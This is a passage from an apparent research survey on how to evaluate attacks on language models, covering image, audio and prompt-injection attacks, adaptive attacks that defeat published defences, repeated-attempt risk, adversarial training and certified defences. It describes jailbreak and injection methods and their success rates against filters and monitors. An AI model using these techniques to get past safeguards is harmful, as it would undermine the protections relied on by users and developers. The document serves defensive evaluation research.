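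An attack that exploits resizing is the image equivalent of hidden text. If *q* is the resizing step, the person sees *x* and the model receives *q(x)*, so what the person sees places little limit on what the model receives. A norm ball describes this attack poorly, because the attacker changes few pixels but may turn a white one black, which is a change of far more than 16 levels. The attacker has to know the final size and the resizing method. If the method averages neighbouring pixels, the attacker can do much less, since the pixels that people see also affect the result.

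Resizing an image may blur away an attacker's small changes, so Aichberger and colleagues approximated the resizing step in their optimisation. Other processing can weaken an attack without stopping it. When Jia and colleagues saved their pictures as JPEG files, average success on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 80.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute some of their failures to the way browsers draw, crop and compress a page.

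### Audio

Recorded sound is also stored as numbers that an attacker can adjust in small steps, so the argument about gradients applies to models that take audio directly. Carlini and colleagues expected audio to bring new vulnerabilities, and Qi and colleagues conjectured that attacks like theirs would work on it, but neither group tested audio attacks. Success with images doesn't show how often an altered recording would work on a current model.

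The attacker's class again depends on who hears the audio. A user who uploads a recording to jailbreak his own session can send noise, while the voice-assistant attacker described earlier needs audio that sounds ordinary. If that attacker plays an altered recording through a loudspeaker, the alteration must also survive echoes and the microphone, much as an altered picture must survive resizing.

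## Choosing an evaluation that matches the attacker

A recording that must fool a listener needs a different test from one that nobody will hear, even if the same model processes both. An evaluator has to decide what the attacker may submit, which part of the model's input they control, who could stop them, how often they can try, what they learn from each attempt, and what counts as success. The attacker's class determines some of these, and the rest depend on the attacker's situation.

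### From class to test

The table works out a test for one attacker from each class. It is an inference from the classes, not a published protocol.

| Attacker and class | What he may submit | Who or what must let it pass | Attempts and feedback | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User jailbreaking a chatbot: unconstrained | Any text in his own messages | Only the provider's filters and account checks | Many, and he sees every answer | A useful answer of a kind the developer trained the model to refuse |
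| Seller steering a shopping assistant: content-constrained | Any text in his own listing that still describes the product | A check that the listing still does its job | Few on the live site, many on a copy he sets up | The assistant recommends the product |
| Job applicant: non-suspicious | Any file that looks like an ordinary application | A recruiter who reads the displayed page | One per vacancy, with little feedback | A higher rank, and the recruiter keeps the application |
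| Someone tampering with a well-known code package: content-preserving | Changes that leave the package working | The package's tests, and users who would miss a lost function | Few, with little feedback | The agent obeys the planted instruction and the package still works |
| Company altering an agreed contract: indistinguishable | The agreed text, with no change that a reader can detect | Someone who compares the displayed pages with the draft | One, with no feedback | The other side's AI system acts on the change and nobody detects it |

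The evaluator should hold constant everything that the attacker can't write. For example, if the attacker writes in a listing that holds 200 characters, a test that allows 2,000 measures a different attacker.

The same input also has to both succeed as an attack and stay within the attacker's limit. Suppose 40% of a set of injections work on the model and 60% look ordinary to a recruiter. The share that do both could be anywhere from 0%, if all the injections that work look odd, to 40%, if they all look ordinary. Multiplying the two rates would give 24% and hide this range.

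If the observer is a person, the evaluator should test with people who don't know that the test is about attacks, and should also show them ordinary documents to count false alarms. If the observer is a filter, the evaluator should test with the version and threshold that the real system uses.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

After many published defences failed, image researchers learned to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that specific defence. The same lesson applies to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

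There were four kinds of defence: extra instructions in the prompt, training on examples of attacks, separate filters, and checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. For the agent tests, the researchers used a search program in which one language model proposes new versions of the injected text and another scores the results. The program then builds on the better versions, for up to 800 queries. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's standard message on 80 cases.

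| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed message | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed message | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
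| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed message never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. With a fixed benchmark, the attacker also goes first, so the defender can train on the attacks.

The row without a defence matters because a defended system can look robust only because the model already resists the attack. An evaluator should also measure how much ordinary work the system still does. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded least often against PIGuard, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with that defence, compared with 74% without one.

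These percentages are shares of cases broken within 800 queries, so they don't show how often a single attempt works. The search also received more feedback than many real attackers would, including the filters' confidence scores. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without being designed for that defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how MELON worked.

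A smaller study, *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026), found the same pattern in a system where a language model explains a logic solver's verdict. A stricter system prompt cut the success rate of injections from 0.61 to 0.14. Attacks that anticipated the new prompt varied in strength, with one raising the rate to 0.43 and another only to 0.22.

The choice of attack can also change which defence looks better. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares a search that alters the characters of a request with an attack that encodes the request as code. Against one filter, the character search kept 26% of the reach it had without a defence, and the encoding kept 6%. Against a different type of defence, the encoding did far better. The pattern was weaker when the experiment also required the target model to comply, and it held in four of six combinations of model and filter. A report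 that gives one success rate without naming the attack can therefore mislead a developer choosing between defences.

### People, text search and gradients

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each scenario combined a user's task with an attacker's goal, and participants wrote the text that the agent would find in a tool's output. They succeeded in every scenario. The search program succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that it also attempted.

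The comparison favours the participants, because the program had one run per scenario, while the participants as a group got credit if any one of them succeeded. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. The contest is good evidence that automated attacks miss weaknesses that people find, but weaker evidence that a typical person is a better attacker than the program.

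In image research, gradient attacks were so reliable that people had little to add. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text. However, they tried a gradient attack on only one of the 12 defences, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. A stronger argument for text-based methods is that they can need far fewer attempts. A standard run of GCG, the gradient attack described earlier, tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. When the search program succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

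But methods that work on text also differ. Under Boreiko and colleagues' limit on unusual text, a program that randomly swapped tokens succeeded about six times as often as PAIR, in which a language model writes the prompts. This result conflicts with a general preference for model-written attacks, although neither study suggests that an attacker needs gradients. The search by Nasr and colleagues could also draw on hundreds of scored attempts, and their reinforcement learning changed the attacking model's weights, whereas PAIR does neither. An evaluator can't tell in advance which method will be strongest against a new defence, so a serious test needs token search, model-written attacks and human attackers.

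### When a less limited attacker does worse

An attacker with fewer limits can always copy one with more. Let *X₁* be the inputs available to the more limited attacker, *X₂* those available to the other, and *S(x)* the chance that input *x* succeeds. Then

$$X_1 \subseteq X_2 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \max_{x \in X_1} S(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X_2} S(x).$$

Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for evaluations in which a system seems more robust to a stronger attacker than to a weaker one. Their examples include papers that report better results against white-box attacks than against black-box ones. The usual explanation is that the search for attacks got stuck and missed inputs the stronger attacker could have used.

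The check applies unchanged to language models and to Qi and colleagues' altered pictures. For requests about violence, pictures altered by at most 32 levels per pixel produced harmful answers more often than those with a looser limit or none. These gaps may be due to chance, or they may arise because the search optimised the pictures to produce a set of derogatory sentences rather than the harmful answers the test measured. In either case, the result without a limit is not the best that an unlimited attacker could do.

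Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case in *Risk Under Pressure*, although they don't use the term. They gave three attacks up to ten steps each. GCG requires the model's weights, while PAIR and a set of ready-made templates do not.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, trained further for safety | 67% | 75% | 83% |

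An attacker with the weights can also use PAIR or the templates, so his true success rate can't be lower than the rate for either of those attacks. GCG did worse here because it ran for only ten steps, which is far too few. A developer who tested only with GCG would conclude that safety training had made Qwen3-4B easier to jailbreak, but results from the other two attacks suggest that it helped.

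The check works only if one attacker's inputs include all of the other's, so it can't compare a content-constrained attacker with a non-suspicious one. The model, the judge and the number of attempts must also be the same for both. Even then, an evaluation whose attacks are all weak can show no inversion.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) therefore proposes a "unit test" that checks the attack before anyone treats its failures as evidence of robustness. One image defence classified 32.32% of altered images correctly under its original attack, 8.16% under a better one and 0.71% under the strongest. Carlini and colleagues' brute-force check of text-search programs had the same purpose.

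### Unknown surrounding text

Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't know the light, distance or angle at which a camera will see it. Gilmer and colleagues note that subtle changes to a sign do not easily survive such variation. Image researchers deal with this by optimising one change δ for its average effect over many simulated conditions *t*:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(t(x+\delta),\, y)\big].$$

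An indirect injector has a similar problem with text. He controls the passage *z*, but usually can't see the context *c*, which includes the system prompt, the user's request, the earlier conversation and the other documents that the agent has read. By analogy, he wants the permitted passage with the highest average chance of success:

$$\max_{z \in Z}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[S(z, c)\big].$$

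The injection that works best in one context may be a poor choice overall. Suppose one injection works 90% of the time when the user asks for a summary and never otherwise, while another works 40% of the time whatever the request. If a quarter of users ask for a summary, the first works only 22.5% of the time overall, less often than the second.

Contest challenges usually test specialised attacks. In the contest by Nasr and colleagues, participants knew the user's task, and Arena participants saw the whole conversation up to the injection. That knowledge is realistic for an attacker who targets a routine job, such as an automatic summary of every incoming email, but not for one who alters a public page and waits for visitors' agents to read it.

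To test that second attacker, an evaluator can let him develop the text on one set of requests and system prompts, then measure how often it succeeds on another. Aichberger and colleagues did this with images for an agent that reads the screen, and images made for a single screen failed on others.

The analogy doesn't extend to measuring the distribution of contexts. Engineers can measure how light and viewing angle vary on a road, but hardly anyone outside an AI company knows what its users ask, and their requests change over time. Evaluators should therefore describe the contexts they used and report separate results for different kinds of request, since a single average depends on their guess about how common each kind is.

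### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still leave a system exposed if the attacker can keep trying. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) relates the chance *p* of getting past each defence to the chance *L* of at least one breach in *N* attacks. With a single layer of defence and independent attempts, the relation is

$$L = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

The lowest and highest rates per attempt in the Arena, 0.5% and 8.5%, give these results:

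| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts needed for at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 139 |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | 99.99% | 8 |

To keep the chance of a breach at 1% over 100 attempts, a developer would have to reduce the rate per attempt to about 0.01%, a fiftieth of the Arena's best result.

Only some attackers can retry. A chatbot user can retry a jailbreak until the provider bans him, and someone who runs the model himself can retry indefinitely. The company with the altered contract has one attempt, and a job applicant has one per vacancy, although he may send the same file to many employers.

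An attacker who plants an injection on a public page gets an attempt each time an agent reads the page, but may learn nothing from the failures. If the agent is a commercial product, the attacker can buy access, practise in his own account, and publish only the version that works. A test should therefore count practice attempts separately from attempts on the victim.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose attacks never work on half of an agent's tasks and work 1% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds is 32% instead of 39%. If attacks always work on one task in 200 and never work on the others, 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task are no more likely to produce a success than one attempt.

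The search program's results show this kind of variation. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, half of the successful searches needed at most about 74 queries. If every query in every case had the same chance of success, nearly all the searches would have succeeded within 800 queries, but only 47% did. Evidently, some cases were harder than others or some searches got stuck. Nasr and colleagues suspect that restarting the search would help.

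Learning from failures has the opposite effect, because it makes later attempts better than average. A contest's success rate also averages over experts and beginners, so a skilled attacker may start well above it. But one failed attempt can alert a defender, who then blocks the rest. Resending identical text may not help if the model answers the same way each time, and copies of one injection on many pages tend to succeed or fail together.

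Contest rules can also distort the success rate. Nasr and colleagues rewarded the shortest successful text, which gave participants a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked. In the PromptGuard challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the defence and 9.3% without it. The difference probably reflects who submitted what, since the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use such rates to measure the effect of a defence.

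### Measuring risk against compute

Counting attempts treats one template and one step of GCG as equal, although each GCG step runs the model on 128 candidates in the version Ehghaghi and colleagues tested. They propose measuring the attacker's effort in arithmetic operations. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens, and they add up the operations used by the target, any attacking model and the judge.

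Let *R(λ)* be the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within λ steps, and *C̄(λ)* the average number of operations spent per request by then. Plotting *R* against *C̄* gives a curve of risk against compute. One summary of the curve is the compute at which the attack reaches a chosen level of risk τ:

$$C_{@\tau} = \min_{\lambda}\big\{\,\bar{C}(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge \tau\,\big\}.$$

Measuring the computation an attack needs can distinguish models with similar success rates. Within ten steps, PAIR jailbroke the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 99% of requests and the 7-billion version on 97%. Reaching a 50% success rate took 15.5 trillion operations per request on the small model and 38.9 trillion on the large one. Within a single model, the computation needed also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm.

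However, the measure mixes resistance with model size. With GCG, reaching 50% took about 20 times as much compute on the larger Qwen model, but most of that increase comes from running a bigger model, since it has 14 times as many parameters and needs proportionally more compute per token. The absolute figures also need checking. Given the average text lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, generating and judging one answer from an 8-billion-parameter model should take more than 30 trillion operations, but their table lists a total of 9.2 trillion for one such model.

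Measuring an attack by compute also leaves out an expert's time, the price of new accounts and the risk of being caught. FAR.AI's dollar estimates are closer to what an attacker would want to know, though they depend on prices that change.

Researchers disagree about what a defence has to achieve. Ehghaghi and colleagues think a developer should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues accept defences that would take an infeasible amount of computation to break, as encryption does, but not ones that a cluster of processors could break in a day. The sensible standard depends on the attacker's situation. A high cost per attack may deter a thief who has to write a new injection for each victim, but it does much less to deter someone who pays once for a universal jailbreak and then shares it.

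### What a benchmark covers

A benchmark can contain many attacks that are nearly all of one kind. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 different attack texts from a public contest, but they come from four scenarios. Chang and colleagues used their nine dimensions to check the coverage of nine benchmarks for prompt injection. Each dimension has two categories, so the 36 possible pairs of dimensions give 144 combinations of categories, four for each pair.

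Nineteen of these combinations, or 13%, were missing from all nine benchmarks. The gaps were mostly among the less common categories, such as hidden, conditional or split attacks and those that change an agent's memory. Of the 36 combinations made up only of such categories, 15 were missing. These figures understate the gaps in typical testing, because a single example in any benchmark counted as coverage and most developers don't run all nine.

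The rewritten office tasks described earlier show why the gaps matter. None of the 40 original injections succeeded against any defence or against the undefended model. Of the rewritten ones, 17.5% succeeded without a defence, 20% against MELON, 7.5% against PromptArmor and 2.5% against CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data. With 40 cases, the difference between MELON and no defence is one successful attack. The sample is too small to rank the defences closely, but it does show that the original cases could not distinguish them.

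Chang and colleagues ask benchmark authors to list the categories and combinations they test, and defence authors to state which they evaluated and which they left out. That would be a clear improvement, but a benchmark could cover all 144 combinations without testing whether a person would have deleted the text, so reports also have to state the attacker's class.

### A reporting template

Xu and colleagues propose a much fuller framework for jailbreaks, with seven measures for attacks, three for defences and four for judges. They point out that a success rate doesn't show whether an attack works reliably from one run to the next or on other models. A shorter list is enough to identify which attacker a result applies to. The table applies this list to the human contest by Nasr and colleagues.

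| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The attacker, his class and the reason for any limit | A third party who plants instructions, with no limit on how they look |
| The part of the input he controls | One passage in the output of a tool |
| Observers and how the test represents them | No human reader; a filter in some challenges |
| What he knows | The user's task and the agent's visible reasoning and actions, but not whether there is a defence |
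| Attempts, feedback and computing cost | Repeated attempts, with the result after each; cost not measured |
| Attack methods and any check of their strength | Text written by people; a search program on 29 of the scenarios |
| Success and who judges it | The agent completes the attacker's task; a program checks, and people settle appeals |
| What the percentage is a share of | Scenarios in which anyone succeeded, or all submissions |
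| Results without the defence, and ordinary work completed | The same task without the defence; ordinary work measured separately |
| What the test leaves out | Unknown requests, and people who might read the text |

Participants beat every challenge, but the row of percentages can give a completely different impression. In one challenge, where MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded. Other rates appear as 0.0%, presumably because of rounding.

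### Are bounded test problems worth having?

Rando and colleagues distinguish research that looks for real security weaknesses from research that tries to understand how models fail. For the second kind, they want formal problems with clear limits, like those the norm ball provided for images, so that researchers can measure progress and build on one another's results. They argue that the field is unlikely to solve a large, vague problem if it can't solve a small, well-defined one.

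They also set out the opposing view, that the field is finally studying the real problem. Everyone knew the norm ball was a simplification, and researchers could invent similar ones for language models, such as limiting attacks to a prefix of fixed length. On this view, they have mostly declined to do so because real attackers have no such limits. The work by Nasr and colleagues fits this approach because it uses varied attacks and a large computing budget. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both papers, so the same researchers can see a use for both kinds of test.

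A defense that works against a limited set of inputs may not work against a wider one, as image researchers found with the norm ball. A user who can type anything can type any 20-token prefix, so if a test finds a prefix that breaks the model, the model is also vulnerable to that user. Withstanding every such prefix doesn't show that the model is safe from the same user, who can try other inputs.

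Bounded problems make claims about attacks and defences easier to compare. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack paper needs only one success under favourable conditions, while readers expect a defence to hold across many models and attackers. When a problem has stated limits, a defence has to hold only within them, and only attacks that stay within them count against it.

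The dispute is sharpest for the user who jailbreaks a chatbot, because any limit on his text is artificial. Other attackers face real limits. A job applicant's résumé must still satisfy a recruiter, and a company must return a contract without visible changes. A test that enforces those limits can be both bounded and realistic, although judging whether a résumé looks ordinary will always be harder than measuring the pixel distance between two images.

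## Which defences and guarantees carry over from images

A defence that works only within a stated limit protects only against attackers who must stay within that limit. Image researchers built two main kinds of defence around the norm ball. Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns, and a certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit can change the system's decision. Researchers have since adapted both to language models, which meant choosing a new limit for text. Agents also allow another kind of defence, which restricts what text can cause an agent to do, regardless of how the text looks.

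### Adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard formula for adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack from the image game, which searches for the permitted change δ that makes the loss *L* largest. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss under that change, averaged over the training data *D*. *T(x)* is the set of permitted changes, which for images is the norm ball. Training has to repeat the attack as the model changes, so a slow attack makes training very slow.

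For a language model, the inner search looks for the change δ* that makes a particular harmful answer *ŷ* most likely. The outer part then makes a refusal *y* more likely and the harmful answer less likely:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*) + \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\in D_u}\big[\log f_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The last term trains the model to answer ordinary questions from a second dataset, *D_u*. Without it, the model could do well by refusing everything.

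R2D2, an earlier method from 2024, let the attacker append a fixed number of tokens, which it found with the slow GCG search. Xhonneux and colleagues chose a different set of permitted changes. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and their attack may move each embedding by a distance of up to ε:

$$T(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon \text{ for every token } i\}$$

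Each token gets its own norm ball. Because embeddings can change smoothly, the attack can follow gradients as it does with pixels, and ten steps were enough. The whole training run used 299 times less computation than R2D2.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on embedding changes, then attacked them with text from GCG, PAIR and a genetic search called AutoDAN. The training made the models much more resistant to all three attacks, and in the best cases no attack succeeded, although the test used only 40 harmful requests. They also found that R2D2 had seemed more useful than it was because its evaluation put harmful requests in the chat format but not ordinary questions. In the chat format, R2D2 often refused harmless questions too, while the models trained on embedding changes refused far fewer.

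### A limit that no user obeys

The limit ε was between 5% and 10% of the average length of a model's token embeddings. If the embeddings of two tokens point in unrelated directions, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that average length, or 14 to 28 times the limit. Replacing a single word would then take an attacker far outside the ball, so the limit excludes nearly everything a chatbot user can do. Almost every point inside the ball corresponds to no text that anyone could type.

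Someone who runs an open model on his own computer can change its embeddings directly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) treats this as a serious threat and describes such attacks as considerably more powerful than text attacks. But this attacker has no reason to keep his changes within ε, so the limit doesn't apply to him either.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why the training still helps. They study a simplified transformer that has no non-linear steps and solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. They train it against embedding changes and prove an upper bound on its error when its input is attacked. The bound falls as the training limit ε grows.

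A calculation much simpler than their proof shows why this is plausible. In the simplified model, a matrix *W* converts inputs to embeddings, so a change δ to the input becomes a change *W*δ to the embedding. Its size satisfies

$$\|W\delta\| \le \sigma_{\max}\|\delta\|,$$

where σ_max, the largest singular value of *W*, is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Training against all embedding changes up to ε therefore covers all input changes up to ε/σ_max. Real text has no such small changes, so the theory suggests a mechanism but guarantees nothing about a chatbot.

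The theory also predicts that the singular values should be neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang added a penalty that makes them more equal, and it improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in tests on six real models and six attacks. This result supports the theory, although the penalty could have helped for some other reason.

### Training on short additions

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained on real tokens and asked how many the training attacks need. Let *M*_train be the length of the string that the attack adds during training, and *M*_test the length that a later attacker adds. In a similar simplified transformer with a prompt of length *N*, their upper bound on the error contains a term that grows in proportion to

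$$N^2 \cdot \frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}.$$

This term stays the same if *M*_train grows with the square root of *M*_test, so if attackers make their strings four times as long, the developer only has to double the length used in training. The result describes how the two lengths grow together, so it doesn't mean that training on 11 tokens stops a 120-token attack. It also assumes that the added string is not much longer than the prompt and that each added item can change only by a limited amount.

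Fu and colleagues then trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens (*M*_train), and attacked them with strings of 5 to 120 tokens (*M*_test). When the attack also used GCG, its success rate rose with the ratio √*M*_test/*M*_train on every model, with a correlation above 0.7. Training on 20-token strings reduced the success of attacks by at least 30% in every setting, even when the attacker used 120 tokens. That training took about 12 to 14 hours per model, versus 18 to 20 hours for 50-token strings.

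They also tried two attacks that do not append an optimised string. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Attack and model | No adversarial training | Trained on 20 tokens | Trained on 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna 7B | 84% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna 7B | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 0% | 0% |

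The training helped unevenly against attacks it did not cover. It stopped DeepInception completely, but PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, still worked often. Longer training strings did not reduce PAIR's success further. A developer could not have predicted either result from the theorem. The training also made the models less useful. Fu and colleagues consider this acceptable because the models still roughly matched Davinci003, but that is an old OpenAI model and a low standard.

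One response is to train on several kinds of attack. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding changes with real-text attacks, such as rephrased requests. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this takes about as long as training on embedding changes alone.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested how well protection against one kind of attack carries over to others in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They used models that score text, either to rank search results or to judge a chatbot's answers during training. Failures are easy to recognise in such models because an irrelevant passage should never outscore a relevant one. Training against a single kind of attack often did little against the rest. For example, training on word swaps or embedding changes did not protect well against inserted sentences.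 Combining training methods worked better. The study did not include chatbots, but indirect injectors also insert text, so a developer shouldn't assume that training against gibberish strings will stop them.

### Erase-and-check

Adversarial training can make attacks fail more often, but it can't prove that the next one will fail. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a procedure for language models that comes with such a proof. It uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe:

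1. Check the whole message.
2. Erase the last token and check what remains, then erase the last two, and continue up to *d* tokens.
3. Reject the message if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the filter recognises a request *P* as harmful, and an attacker appends at most *d* tokens to disguise it. One of the shortened versions is exactly *P*, so the procedure must reject the message. The proof does not depend on what the tokens are or how the attacker found them.

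The certificate therefore covers the same share of harmful requests as the filter catches when they are unaltered. That share was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues had trained for the task. When the procedure erased up to 20 tokens, it accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

Covering up to 20 appended tokens takes 21 checks, one for the whole message and one for each shortened version. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the procedure has to try every possible set of positions. For a 30-token input with up to 3 inserted tokens, the number of checks is

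$$\binom{30}{0}+\binom{30}{1}+\binom{30}{2}+\binom{30}{3} = 1+30+435+4{,}060 = 4{,}526.$$

Covering up to 20 inserted tokens in the same input would take more than a billion checks. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds when covering two inserted tokens to 28 seconds when covering six.

Each check is also another chance to wrongly reject a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would reject about 2% of harmless prompts and 4,526 checks would reject 99%. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because the shortened versions resemble one another. Kumar and colleagues had also trained DistilBERT to accept shortened versions of harmless prompts, and the filter still accepted 99.2% of harmless prompts when the procedure erased up to six tokens.

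They also propose faster versions that give up the guarantee. One, which checks a random 30% of the shortened messages, caught more than 90% of harmful requests with GCG strings of up to 20 tokens. However, they had optimised those strings against the filter alone, and an attacker who knew about the erasing could optimise against the whole procedure.

The certificate covers an attacker who leaves a recognisable request intact and adds a short string to it. A jailbreak user can instead put the request in cipher, split it into harmless questions or let PAIR rewrite it, and then no shortened version contains the original. He can also put the string before the question, as boundary point jailbreaking does, so that erasing tokens from the end removes the question first.

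Another reason the guarantee doesn't help against an injector is that it only ensures that harmful text stays flagged after somebody adds to it. An injector adds a harmful instruction to a harmless page, so erasing the instruction just restores that page.

### Randomised smoothing

A second kind of certificate depends on random noise. The system makes many noisy copies of an input *x*, runs a detector *f* on each, and averages the results:

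$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}[f(z)]$$

Here *z* is a noisy copy of *x*, and *p(z|x)* describes the noise. If the noise often hides the attacker's change, that change can move the average by only a limited amount.

For images, the usual noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. If the average on the original is *p_A* and the attacker moves the image by a straight-line distance *r*, the new average is at least

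$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and *p_A* = 0.99, the average is certain to stay above one half for any change up to 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The images that Carlini and colleagues used to attack three open systems had moved by average distances of 0.86 to 3.91, so a certificate of this size would not have covered a typical one. Image certificates can be too small even for the attacker they suit.

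For text, the noise can mask each token with probability β. If the attacker replaces *k* tokens, the noise hides all of them with probability β^*k*, and in that case the detector can't tell the altered message from the original. The average on the altered message is therefore at least

$$p_A - (1 - \beta^k).$$

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, use this bound and a stronger one for noise that swaps tokens at random. With β = 0.1 and a detector that never misses the original, the masking bound is 0.1 for one replaced token, 0.01 for two and 0.0001 for four. Guarantees this small are useful only if the system rejects messages on very little evidence. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, so the system rejects a message if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. Even then, the masking bound covers at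 most four replaced tokens. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 in six of their tests, the average number of tokens covered fell to zero.

The certificate covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens when GPT-4o was the detector, with random swaps and the low threshold. Chen and colleagues used a million noisy copies to certify each request. They set the threshold using ordinary prompts from a benchmark, so, as they acknowledge, they have no independent estimate of how many honest messages it would reject.

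A certificate that covered many more changes would also be wrong for short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that about three well-chosen changes can make a typical request in their test harmless. Unlike a small change in pixels, replacing two or three words can reverse a sentence's meaning. Certificates have more room to improve on longer text. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, they estimated that the harmful meaning would survive more than 14 changes, while the certificates covered about 7.

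They also certified a setting meant to represent appended strings. The system added padding after the request and applied noise to everything except the request's first ten tokens. With Llama 3 8B, the certificate covered an average of 6.41 token replacements. These are replacements within the padded text, so the certificate doesn't cover an appended string of arbitrary length.

Certificates give a lower limit on robustness and strong attacks an upper limit, so Chen and colleagues also attacked eight configurations, one of them undefended. They used 20-token strings optimised through the whole system, including any defence. On Llama 3 8B with a perplexity filter, the system refused every harmful request when they left the filter out of the optimisation, but none when they included it. The other three defences without randomness also failed almost completely on all three models. Randomised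 defences still refused 62% to 88% of requests, but Chen and colleagues warn that noise can make attack strings harder to find without removing the weakness. They identified refusals by looking for set phrases, so they counted an answer without those phrases as a successful attack even if it was useless.

### Where a short limit is real

A jailbreak user can fill the model's context window, and the author of a web page can write thousands of words, so a limit of 20 appended tokens or two replaced tokens describes neither attacker. Such a limit would fit an attacker who has to deliver fixed content through a very small space.

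Suppose a contact form accepts 30 tokens, and a scammer has to send a particular 27-token text that the filter recognises. He can add up to three tokens, and the 4,526 checks cover every position where he could put them. But the guarantee fails if he can reword the text, as most spammers can. It holds only if the field is short and he has to send fixed content, such as a long payment address.

The pixel limit has a similarly narrow use in the contract example, if the other company's model reads the pages as images. A Gaussian certificate would then cover some of the pixel changes that a reader won't notice.

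With a short form field, the system also knows which tokens came from the outsider, so it could mask them every time. With β = 1, the bound for masked text becomes *p_A*, however many tokens the attacker writes. The guarantee is complete, but the system can't use any information from the field. An agent can't ignore an email it has to summarise, but it can ignore the email when deciding whether to make a payment.

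### Separating instructions from data

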